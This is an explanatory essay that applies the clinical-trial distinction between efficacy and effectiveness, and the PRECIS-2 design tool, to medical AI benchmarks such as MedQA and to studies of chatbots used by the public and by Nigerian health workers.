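# Efficacy and effectiveness: a clinical trial distinction applied to AI benchmarks and AI in use

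## What do efficacy and effectiveness mean in clinical trials?

In clinical research, efficacy is how well a treatment works under ideal, controlled conditions, and effectiveness is how well it works in routine use, with ordinary users and settings. A drug can work well in a specialist hospital, where staff choose the patients carefully and check that they take their tablets, but less well for an ordinary family doctor's patients. Similarly, an AI system that scores well on a test may help less once people rely on it in their work.

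Researchers measure both efficacy and effectiveness mainly with randomised controlled trials. They randomly assign people, or groups such as clinics, to two or more options and then compare the outcomes. Random assignment tends to make the groups being compared alike in every other respect, including those nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the options. The comparator is the option that the new one is compared with, such as a placebo or the care that patients usually get.

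In the 1950s, trialists thought the purpose of a clinical trial was obvious. In 1966 Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, pointed out that cancer researchers were running some trials to find out whether a drug had promise and others to decide how to treat the next patient. A year later, the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued more broadly, in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, that most trials were badly formulated because the investigators had not chosen between two radically different problems. An explanatory trial aims to understand what a treatment does, while a pragmatic trial aims to decide "which of the two treatments should we prefer?" Most investigators had taken the explanatory approach by default. As a result, Schwartz, Flamant and Lellouch (1970) argued in *L'essai thérapeutique chez l'homme*, rigorous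 trials too often produced conclusions that were "true" but unusable.

### The radiotherapy example

Schwartz and Lellouch described a hypothetical cancer trial. Doctors believe that a drug makes tumours more sensitive to radiation, and patients must take it for 30 days before radiotherapy. The treatment group therefore starts radiotherapy on day 31, and the trial's designers must decide when the comparison group should start.

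If the researchers want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, the comparison group also has to wait until day 31 for radiotherapy, with no active treatment before then, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. But if they want to know how to treat a newly diagnosed patient, the comparison group has to start radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would delay it for a month without a reason.

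A little arithmetic makes the conflict plain. Let A be the success rate with the drug followed by delayed radiotherapy, B the rate with delayed radiotherapy alone, and C the rate with immediate radiotherapy. The explanatory trial measures A − B and the pragmatic trial measures A − C. The two are related by the cost of waiting, C − B:

A − C = (A − B) − (C − B)

If the success rates were, hypothetically, 60% for A, 50% for B and 65% for C, the explanatory trial would correctly find that the drug adds 10 percentage points. But a doctor who prescribed the drug on that evidence would lower patients' chances by 5 points compared with C. The pragmatic trial would find this loss, but not whether the drug did nothing or the delay outweighed its benefit. Any two-arm trial of the drug leaves either B or C unmeasured, however many patients it enrols. A three-arm trial would measure all three, but some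 people with cancer would still be asked to wait a month for no benefit.

Some results settle both questions. If the drug with delayed radiotherapy does no better than delayed radiotherapy alone, and waiting does patients no good, then the drug is not worth giving. If the drug with delayed radiotherapy beats immediate radiotherapy despite the delay, the drug must have had an effect. Real trials have differed in the same way. Some studies of short and long courses of radiotherapy before cancer surgery imposed an equal delay on both groups, while others let surgeons operate as soon as the short course ended.

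### How the choice shapes a trial

The aim also determines which patients a trial should admit. For an explanatory trial, investigators pick people who are likely to follow the regimen and to show a difference if one exists. They may first check whether people remember to take their tablets and exclude those who forget. For a pragmatic trial, they draw patients from the population to which the result will apply. Treatment follows a strict protocol in an explanatory trial, while each doctor in a pragmatic trial can adapt it. Investigators use placebos mainly in explanatory trials, to remove the influence of patients' beliefs. In a pragmatic trial, that influence counts as part of the treatment's effect.

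Efficacy and effectiveness trials also differ in the outcomes they measure. *Attitudes in Clinical Trials* (Armitage, 1998) contrasts measures of biological significance, such as tumour shrinkage, with practical ones, such as symptom relief and length of survival. Tumour shrinkage is often a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the result people care about.

Two trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, show how much such designs can differ. Both were published in 1986 and gave heart-attack patients the same dose. The ISAM trial enrolled 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, excluded those who were over 75 or whose symptoms had begun more than six hours earlier, and used a placebo. The Italian GISSI trial enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90% of the units in the country, accepted them up to twelve hours after symptoms began, and left the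 rest of their care to the hospital. In GISSI, 10.7% of the patients on streptokinase died within 21 days, compared with 13% of the others. ISAM found no significant difference in deaths, and its investigators instead emphasized enzyme measurements of damage to the heart muscle. Much of GISSI's clear result came from its size, so the comparison doesn't prove that pragmatic designs are better, but simple entry rules and limited data collection made that size possible.

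Some patients in a trial stop the treatment, switch to another or leave. Schwartz and Lellouch reasoned that, from an explanatory standpoint, a patient who withdraws was probably unsuited to the treatment and should be left out of the comparison. From a pragmatic standpoint, the patient should stay in the randomly assigned group, because withdrawals are part of what happens when doctors prescribe the treatment. Intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned, regardless of what the patients did afterward.

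Intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, is now the standard main analysis for both efficacy and effectiveness trials. This is partly because of a trial of the drug anturane in people who had already had a heart attack. The investigators left some patients out of the results they sent to the US Food and Drug Administration, and when a reanalysis put those patients back, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. People who keep taking a drug differ from people who stop, so leaving out the second group loses the comparability that randomisation created. Armitage accepts this argument but notes that patients in a trial may abandon treatment more or less often than patients in routine care, in which case the trial reflects practice poorly. He also notes that including patients who never took the drug dilutes its measured effect.

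Armitage describes a simple model as one remedy. Suppose that 70% of the drug group take the drug, and that the whole group does 14 points better on average than the comparison group. If the other 30% would have fared the same in either group, the entire difference comes from the 70%, and the drug's effect on them is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points. The pragmatic estimate is then 14 points and the explanatory estimate is 20. Armitage cautions that the assumption is reasonable for deaths but less so for symptoms, which may depend on how patients feel about the group they are in. He also reports that Schwartz and Lellouch supported intention-to-treat only for departures from treatment that the protocol had authorised as part of the strategy under test. They saw other departures from protocol as a sign of unsatisfactory research.

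The two aims also require different statistics. Researchers usually limit the risk of finding a difference that does not exist and the risk of missing one that does. For someone choosing a treatment, the first mistake is harmless if the outcome already accounts for side effects and expense, because either of two equally good treatments will do. The serious mistake is to recommend the worse treatment. At the conventional limits of 5% for a false finding and 20% for a missed one, the probability of that mistake is far below one in 100,000, so a conventional trial is larger than the decision requires. Schwartz and Lellouch proposed planning pragmatic trials around this error alone, which would cut the number of patients by more than half. Trialists did not adopt the idea. Armitage thought it too simple, since doctors rarely change their practice because of one trial, especially when the difference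 is not significant.

### Where the words efficacy and effectiveness come from

Later authors introduced the terms "efficacy" and "effectiveness", which do not mean quite the same as "explanatory" and "pragmatic". In 1967 "explanatory" meant aimed at understanding, typically of a mechanism, whereas efficacy concerns a treatment's effect under ideal conditions. In the radiotherapy example, a month without treatment isolates the action of the drug but is not ideal care. Conversely, a trial with the best surgeons in the best hospital may measure what an operation can achieve without showing why it works. Armitage merges the two pairs of terms, defining the explanatory attitude by its ideal conditions, and most later writers do the same. In current usage, an explanatory trial tests whether and how a treatment can have an effect, while a pragmatic trial helps people decide which of the available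 options to use.

Credit for the newer pair of terms, efficacy and effectiveness, usually goes to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane and his 1972 book. Armitage credits him, as does Haynes (1999) in *Can it work?*, which phrases efficacy as "Can it work?" and effectiveness as "Does it work in practice?" It adds efficiency, which relates the effect to the resources it consumes. But in 1978 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, compiled definitions of efficacy for *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies*, and its table lists both Cochrane and US drug law as using efficacy and effectiveness interchangeably. The agency itself tied effectiveness to average conditions of use. On this evidence, Cochrane's readers probably did more than he did to draw a sharp contrast between the two words.

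Both kinds of trial are useful, because a company deciding whether to keep developing a drug needs to know if it can work at all, and a health service needs to know whether to offer it. Schwartz and Lellouch conceded by the end of their 1967 paper that most real problems contain elements of both kinds, for ethical reasons, and Armitage expected the two attitudes to compete within any one trial. Armitage judged in 1998 that practice leaned very heavily towards the pragmatic, but a year later Haynes wrote in *Can it work?* that almost all trials assess efficacy. Both may have been right. Armitage was thinking of the treatments, which are nearly always ones that a doctor might prescribe, and Haynes was thinking of the patients, whom investigators select with great care.

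### PRECIS and PRECIS-2

A trial can be pragmatic in its treatments and explanatory in its patients, so a single label will not describe it. Between 2005 and 2008, a group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary (PRECIS), which they published in 2009. It set out ten design choices as the spokes of a wheel, with the explanatory extreme near the hub and the pragmatic extreme at the rim. Users complained that it had no scoring scale and too little guidance. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues revised it with the help of more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers, and published the new version in *The PRECIS-2 tool* (2015). PRECIS-2 has nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic).

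The tool is for teams that are still designing their trial. The team first states whether it is asking if the intervention can work under ideal conditions or if it does work under usual ones. It then makes a design choice in each domain, and imagining the two extremes beforehand may help. Next, it scores the choices and marks them on the wheel, leaving a domain blank if it is unsure. Finally, it compares the wheel with the stated aim and revises whatever does not fit.

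The table's scores for the first six domains come from worked examples by Loudon and colleagues. The last three rows describe designs near the pragmatic end.

| Domain | What the team asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are the participants to the people who would get this treatment in usual care? | A trial in Bell's palsy required a hospital specialist to confirm a diagnosis that family doctors usually make: 2 |
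| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | An asthma trial sent out postal questionnaires: 2. It later recruited at clinic visits as well: 3 |
| Setting | How different is the place from the places where usual care happens? | A trial for shoulder pain ran in a single army medical centre: 2 |
| Organisation | How far do staff, skills and resources exceed those of usual care? | An intensive-care trial relied on extra staff and equipment at academic centres: 1 |
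| Flexibility of delivery | How free are the providers to give the treatment in their own way? | A trial of an infusion at caesarean section prescribed the details, including how to manage complications: 2 |
| Flexibility of adherence | How hard does the trial push participants to keep to the treatment? | A music therapy trial let sessions follow the responses of each autistic child: 5 |
| Follow-up | How much more closely does the trial track participants than usual care would? | Researchers make no extra contact and take outcomes from ordinary medical records |
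| Primary outcome | How directly does the main outcome matter to participants? | The trial counts deaths or relief of symptoms |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data enters the main analysis? | Everyone counts in the group that chance assigned |

Raters always compare a trial with usual care in the place where people will apply the result, so the same feature can earn different scores. A trial run only in highly specialised intensive care units is pragmatic in its setting if the results are for such units, but more explanatory if they are for all intensive care. The scores measure only applicability, so a trial with a 5 on every spoke can still be biased.

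Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, tested whether different people give a trial the same scores by asking 19 experienced raters to score up to 15 trial protocols. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when the differences in scores come from the trials rather than from the raters. It exceeded 0.65 in seven of the nine domains. It was lower for recruitment (0.60) and adherence (0.57), probably because the protocols described them poorly. These figures come from twelve raters and ten protocols, since only seven raters finished all 15, and some of them varied with the sample. For the primary outcome, the correlation was 0.44 among the seven raters and 0.66 among the twelve.

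The same team tested whether the scores could distinguish trials that two of its members had judged more pragmatic from those they had judged more explanatory. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the domains ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. With only 15 trials, every confidence interval included 0.5, so the word "reasonable" in the paper's title seems too strong.

Agreement was much lower in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool* (Willis, Shiely and colleagues, 2025), in which two pairs of reviewers, each made up of a clinician and a methodologist, scored the same 30 published trials. The highest kappa within pairs was 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Having each pair settle on a consensus score did not help. The two studies are not strictly comparable. Basic kappa treats scores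 of 4 and 5 as a disagreement, whereas the intraclass correlation gives partial credit for close scores, and the 30 trials were mostly pragmatic, which left less variation for reviewers to agree on. When Willis and colleagues counted scores within one point of each other as agreement, it rose above 70% in eight domains, and they suggest a three-point scale for reviews of published work. A score that an outsider assigns from a publication is therefore reliable only to within about one point, which also matters when applying these domains to an AI benchmark.

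### Terms from AI testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Validation on held-out data tests a model on examples that developers kept out of its training. It can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but the held-out examples often come from the same source as the training data, such as one hospital's records, and a good result may not carry over to another source. A large language model is an AI model that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can answer questions or write computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Deployment is the use of an AI system by its real users for real purposes, and the evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a system's test scores and its performance in deployment. An uplift study compares how people perform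 with and without access to an AI system.

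## How far does an AI benchmark resemble an efficacy trial?

Researchers who run a benchmark control the tasks, the instructions and the scoring, much as investigators in an efficacy trial control the patients, the treatment and the measurements. Trialists built PRECIS-2 to rate the design choices in a randomised trial from 1 (explanatory) to 5 (pragmatic). The same scale can be used to compare a benchmark with an efficacy trial one choice at a time, but this is an illustration and not an established use of the tool.

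MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, is a good one to compare with an efficacy trial. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 set aside for testing. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, gives his travel and sexual history, temperature and urine results, and asks for the most likely cause. For copyright reasons, the team deleted a wrong option from each English question, leaving four, so guessing scores 25%. The best system in 2020 scored 36.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview model later reached 96%, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025).

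The scores below assume that people with symptoms will ask a chatbot at home what is wrong with them. The same questions would be close to ideal if medical students were using the chatbot to revise for the exam. The scores follow the descriptions of a 1 and a 5 for each domain in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021).

| Domain | What to ask of the benchmark | MedQA | Rough score |
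|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who wrote the questions, and do they resemble users' own? | Writers of real and mock exams wrote them to test doctors. Each has one right answer | 1 |
| Recruitment | How did the questions reach the test? | The team gathered them from public sources online. None came from a person seeking help | 1 |
| Setting | Where does the model run? | On researchers' computers or a developer's servers, with no patient or clinic involved | 1 |
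| Organisation | What expertise and computing does the model get? | This varies. Jin and colleagues gave their systems 18 textbooks to search. Other testers may refine the prompt or let the model try several times | 1 to 3 |
| Flexibility of delivery | Is the prompt fixed? | Usually. Each question arrives complete, and the model cannot ask the patient for more information | 1 |
| Flexibility of adherence | Does the answer count as if every user followed it? | Yes. No user can misread or ignore it | 1 |
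| Follow-up | Does anyone measure anything over time? | No. The test ends with the answer | Blank |
| Primary outcome | Does the score matter to a user? | Only indirectly. Correct answers are a proxy outcome for good care | 1 |
| Primary analysis | Do failed and repeated runs count? | All 1,273 questions count if testers mark failed runs as wrong and do not report only the best of several runs | Up to 5 |

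Some of the tool's rows fit benchmarks badly. A trial earns a 5 for follow-up if it tracks patients no more closely than usual care would, so MedQA would formally earn a 5 because it has no patients to track. Norton and colleagues advise leaving the adherence score blank when patients have no chance to depart from the treatment, as during an operation. But a person at home can ignore a chatbot, so a benchmark that assumes perfect adherence deserves its 1. The high score for analysis is also less impressive than it looks, because exam questions, unlike patients, cannot abandon a treatment.

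Medical benchmarks differ in realism. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts them into three levels, from tests of a single skill, through dialogue and the use of software tools, to the operation of a whole clinical system. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixtures. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests, which Gong and colleagues describe as a gap between knowledge and practice. But the two groups of tests differ in their questions, their scoring and the models tested, so the difference in scores does not measure how much a model's performance would fall in a clinic. One study in the same review allows a more informative comparison because only the format changed. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case descriptions and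 62.7% in conversations with several turns.

### Why a benchmark is closer to a laboratory test

MedQA's scores put it near the explanatory end of the scale, but it lacks the patients, random assignment and comparator, such as a doctor working without AI, that even the most explanatory trial has. An efficacy trial estimates the difference between two options, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model is right.

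The difference matters because a model's accuracy doesn't determine how much it helps. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. If they ignore a model that is right 95% of the time, they will still diagnose 80% correctly. But they could reach 90% with a model that is right only 60% of the time, if it correctly diagnoses half of the cases they miss and they take its advice only on those.

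The benefit also depends on what people were doing before. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes studies of AI that reads electrocardiograms and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping poorly. In primary care, the flags led doctors to order more heart scans for those patients and diagnose more cases. Among hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists, diagnoses rose by a similar proportion without any increase in scanning. The share of scans that found the condition rose from 20.2% to 34.2%, apparently because doctors consulted cardiologists about the flagged patients. A test of the software alone could not have predicted this difference between the two settings.

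A benchmark is a good way to compare models with one another. Every model answers the same questions, so random assignment is unnecessary. But a benchmark does not compare the models with current care.

A closer counterpart in drug development is the laboratory test. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, placed the testing of algorithms beside test-tube and animal experiments. Reva Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, similarly describe benchmarking as testing "in silico", meaning by computer alone. Park and colleagues set out five phases, which reduce to three steps:

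1. Researchers test the model alone, on a benchmark or on stored patient records.
2. They run a controlled experiment in which intended users do set tasks with and without the system. This is the nearer match to an efficacy trial.
3. They run a trial in routine use, or observe what happens there. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, for instance, reports a pragmatic trial in 16 Kenyan facilities.

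Park and colleagues stress that studies should compare people using the tool with people working without it, since most medical AI is meant to help a person decide. Comparing the model with doctors does not test whether it gives that help.

Some tests fall between the steps, such as silent testing, in which a model processes live cases but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. This shows whether the model works on real records, but not whether anyone would act on its output. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, recommends starting prospective tests with silent or simulated work, and states that its scores do not justify letting a model diagnose or treat patients on its own.

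Observation in routine use has a different weakness, which is that without a comparison group it cannot show that a model caused a change in patients' outcomes. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring a model's accuracy from monitoring patients' outcomes, and both from trials. Monitoring outcomes can catch a problem that monitoring accuracy would miss, such as a model that stays accurate but loses its benefit because staff have stopped acting on its alerts. Their review covers models that predict risks, and they regard their framework as necessary but insufficient for language models.

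### When a benchmark measures the wrong ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. A model might diagnose exam cases well but do worse with patients who leave out important symptoms. Its score would accurately measure its skill on exam cases, but that skill would not transfer to those patients, much as a drug can have good efficacy but poor effectiveness. If the model had instead memorised the exam answers, its score would not show that it could diagnose even exam cases, just as a drug trial would not show efficacy if the laboratory had mixed up the blood samples.

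MedQA's questions were freely available online, so they and their answers may be in a language model's training data. Setting aside some questions for testing does not prevent this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that the risk of contamination, in which test material enters a model's training data, was widespread and that developers had not reduced it.

A benchmark can also fail to measure the skill it is meant to test even when models haven't memorised the answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians rated popular benchmarks on how much reasoning and image reading they demanded. Models can answer some questions about medical images using only the text, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

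Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that developers build benchmarks from licensing exams without checking whether those benchmarks represent clinical work, although they could use data to check. A licensing exam may be a reasonable test for a person who has also spent years training on wards, because it needs to cover only part of what a doctor must be able to do. A model may have the abilities that the exam covers but lack the rest.

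New, unpublished questions address memorising but not poor transfer, which an experiment with users can reveal. Such experiments have validity problems too. For example, if the outcome is a reviewer's rating of written answers, AI may raise the rating by making the answers longer and more fluent without improving the reasoning.

### What a trial of an old model can show

A drug stays the same while investigators test it, but developers replace AI models every few months. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 reports published between January 2023 and June 2026, of which only 84 were randomised trials. For each report that named a model in its title or abstract, they measured the time from the newest named model's release to the report's publication. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and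 three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Across all types of report, the mean rose from about four months to about 18 over the period.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' delay mainly to the choice of model, not to the time trials take. Of the trials that named a model, 62% studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

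This evidence is weaker than it looks because the last comparison rests on 22 trials and the method counts each study as having tested the newest release in the model's family at the time of publication. A trial that spent two years on an early version would count as a test of a recent one. Other trials may have started with a current model that its developer abandoned before they reported their results. Trial length may therefore matter more than the team concludes, and trials may often have used older versions than the figures suggest.

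The survey also found that only half of these trials specified the version they tested. But it searched titles and abstracts, so some of the others may have given the version in the body of the paper.

How useful an old trial remains depends on why it came out as it did. If a chatbot failed to improve people's decisions because its advice was wrong, a newer model could reverse the result. If people ignored correct advice, greater accuracy alone would not help, although a newer model might explain itself better or ask more useful questions. A trial that found a benefit remains informative if the new model does the same job at least as well and people use it in the same way. Investigators can keep their results useful for longer by recording what users asked, what the model answered and what users then did.

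Some findings may still apply after a model is replaced because they concern the work around it. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, a review of four systems in use, concluded that benefits depended on both the model's ability and how well the product fitted into the work. But the comparator can also become outdated, because people in a comparison group may now consult chatbots on their own, which was less likely when the first trials began.

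Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model is a replaceable part, or planning from the start to adopt newer models. This keeps the evidence current, but if the model changes partway through a trial, the result is an average over two systems and may describe neither. Fixing the version avoids this problem, but the result will become outdated. A benchmark can help in either case, because researchers can rerun it after every update. If the new version does worse on tasks that mattered in the trial, they have reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds.

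### What role should benchmarks have?

Benchmarks have practical advantages over trials. They are cheap, they give every model the same test, and other researchers can repeat them. They can also include rare emergencies that might never occur in a trial of ordinary size, and no patient is at risk if a model gets one wrong.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark rankings carry over to other tasks. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared how prediction algorithms ranked on randomly generated tasks, on clinically meaningful tasks and on two hospital datasets. Conclusions about which algorithm did better agreed in 76% to 92% of comparisons, significantly more often than chance. This supports using tests that take little effort to create when choosing between methods. It does not show that the higher-ranked algorithm would help patients, and two datasets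 are too few to establish that rankings generally carry over between hospitals.

In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should use benchmarks only to find candidates for further study, and should justify deployment with other evidence, such as prospective studies. They point out that some models with top scores have failed at related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. The second observation is a problem for their own proposal, because a benchmark used as a filter will exclude some models that could help patients. A low bar that removes plainly incompetent models is easier to defend than a rule of testing only the top scorers.

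Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, give benchmarks a larger part. They consider them necessary, and blame the evaluation–deployment gap on assumptions that nobody has written down. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that users describe their symptoms as a doctor would. Researchers can test these by comparing benchmark questions with real ones. Outcome assumptions concern what happens next, for example that users follow the advice. No benchmark can test these, because it contains no record of what people did. Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum:

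performance in deployment − performance on the benchmark ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

Each Γ is the change in performance when researchers drop one assumption. The sum is approximate, and the size of each term can depend on the order in which they drop the assumptions, so the team uses the sum only to rank the assumptions by how much they need testing. In the one trial the team analysed, task and outcome assumptions each accounted for about half of the gap.

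They propose that a benchmark's designers record the assumptions on a BenchmarkCard, stating who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. Anyone planning to use a model would then note which of these conditions will hold in their own setting. These questions overlap with several PRECIS-2 domains, including eligibility, adherence and primary outcome.

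The card is the starting point for what they call staged evaluation, which has five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect data on real interactions.
3. Test the task assumptions, and improve the model where its performance drops.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by their importance and by the evidence that already exists.
5. Test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

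Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that this would cost too much by saying that a few samples from the deployment setting are enough to test task assumptions. But a small sample can easily miss a real difference, and they acknowledge that passing such a test is not sufficient and that nobody has yet validated BenchmarkCards. Closing the gap would also show only that a system performs in use as it did in testing. Finding out whether it improves on usual care would still require a comparator.

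Both proposals lead to more experiments with people, and these have few common standards. Even the word "uplift" varies in meaning. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help AI might give people planning harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern validity: whether the outcome measures the intended ability, whether access to AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth concerns openness, so that others can check and repeat the work. The guidelines include keeping the model's version fixed and watching for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway.

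For new causal claims, the guidelines also lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005. With the conventional 20% risk of missing a real effect, this requires about 70% more participants. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI has some effect, because others will cite and build on it, but less sense for a hospital choosing between two acceptable ways of working, for the reason Schwartz and Lellouch gave. Recruiting the extra participants also gives the model more time to go out of date.

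## What happened when medical AI moved from tests to patients?

Researchers have already run such experiments in medicine, from online role-play to trials in working clinics. The results vary with how close the experiment came to routine care and what the researchers measured.

### Chatbots and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team then recruited 1,298 UK adults, asked them to imagine being the patient, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model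 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often but did better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean 1.76 times as many correct answers. If a third of the people using a model were right (odds of 0.5), about 47% of the control group would have been right (odds of 0.88).

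In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Even when a model named a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so users did little better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

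Tests without people did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario. The team also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the scenarios in which they did well were not the ones in which people did well.

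### Breaking down the gap

Raman and colleagues applied their formula for the gap to this experiment, dropping one assumption at a time.

| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| The model's answer to a single message in a participant's own words | 83% | −12 |
| The model's answers over a whole conversation with a participant | 64% | −19 |
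| The participant's final answer | 34% | −30 |

The three changes add up to the whole gap:

34 − 95 = (−12) + (−19) + (−30) = −61

The first two changes come from task assumptions, and the last comes from the outcome assumption that people will act on the model's output.

The sizes of the first two changes depend on the order in which the researchers drop the assumptions. If they had started with whole conversations about the doctors' full descriptions, the model would have had little left to ask, and its score might have fallen only to 90%. Switching to participants' own words would then have accounted for the other 26 points instead of 12. The two changes would still add up to 31 points, because the score would still start at 95% and end at 64%. The analysis therefore supports the combined figure better than it supports the claim that conversation lowered the score more than wording did.

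The even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on how researchers score the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations by Bean and colleagues' count. With the average of those figures, task assumptions would account for about 26 percentage points and outcome assumptions for about 35.

The control group was roughly 13 points ahead of the people using models. For someone deciding whether to offer people a chatbot, that comparison matters more than the 61-point gap.

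Raman and colleagues call the 34% "deployment performance", but the participants were acting as patients. They had no symptoms, read a written description of the case, and had to consult the model at least once. Real patients know how they feel and have more reason to try hard, but they may also be frightened or fail to notice an important symptom, so it is unclear whether they would do better or worse. The experiment is closer to an efficacy trial than to routine use, so the gap appeared before deployment. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but are unsure whether their users would also do better.

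### Second opinions for health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 visits by real patients to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each visit, a community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote a care plan. A model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The model was a September 2024 version of o1-mini, according to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The comparator was the health worker's original plan for the same patient.

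For ethical reasons, neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient independently, then rated both plans without knowing which one came after the feedback. A software error had kept the plans in the same order in the early visits, so the main analysis of these ratings covers 450 later visits.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the feedback, and in 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine that the patient needed, but the number of tests that the physicians considered of little use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

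Academic doctors who saw only the written records were more favourable. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. In the academic doctors' ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. In the physicians' ratings of the same patients, it fell by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

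Much of this disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors saw more value than the physicians did in the extra care the model recommended. The academic doctors had trained for longer and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the treatment would work for them. The study's results can't show which group was right.

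As a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if nobody had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers planned fewer unnecessary malaria tests. They also planned 27 more anaemia tests, which would have found only one more case. About 11% of the patients in this analysis had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more appropriate.

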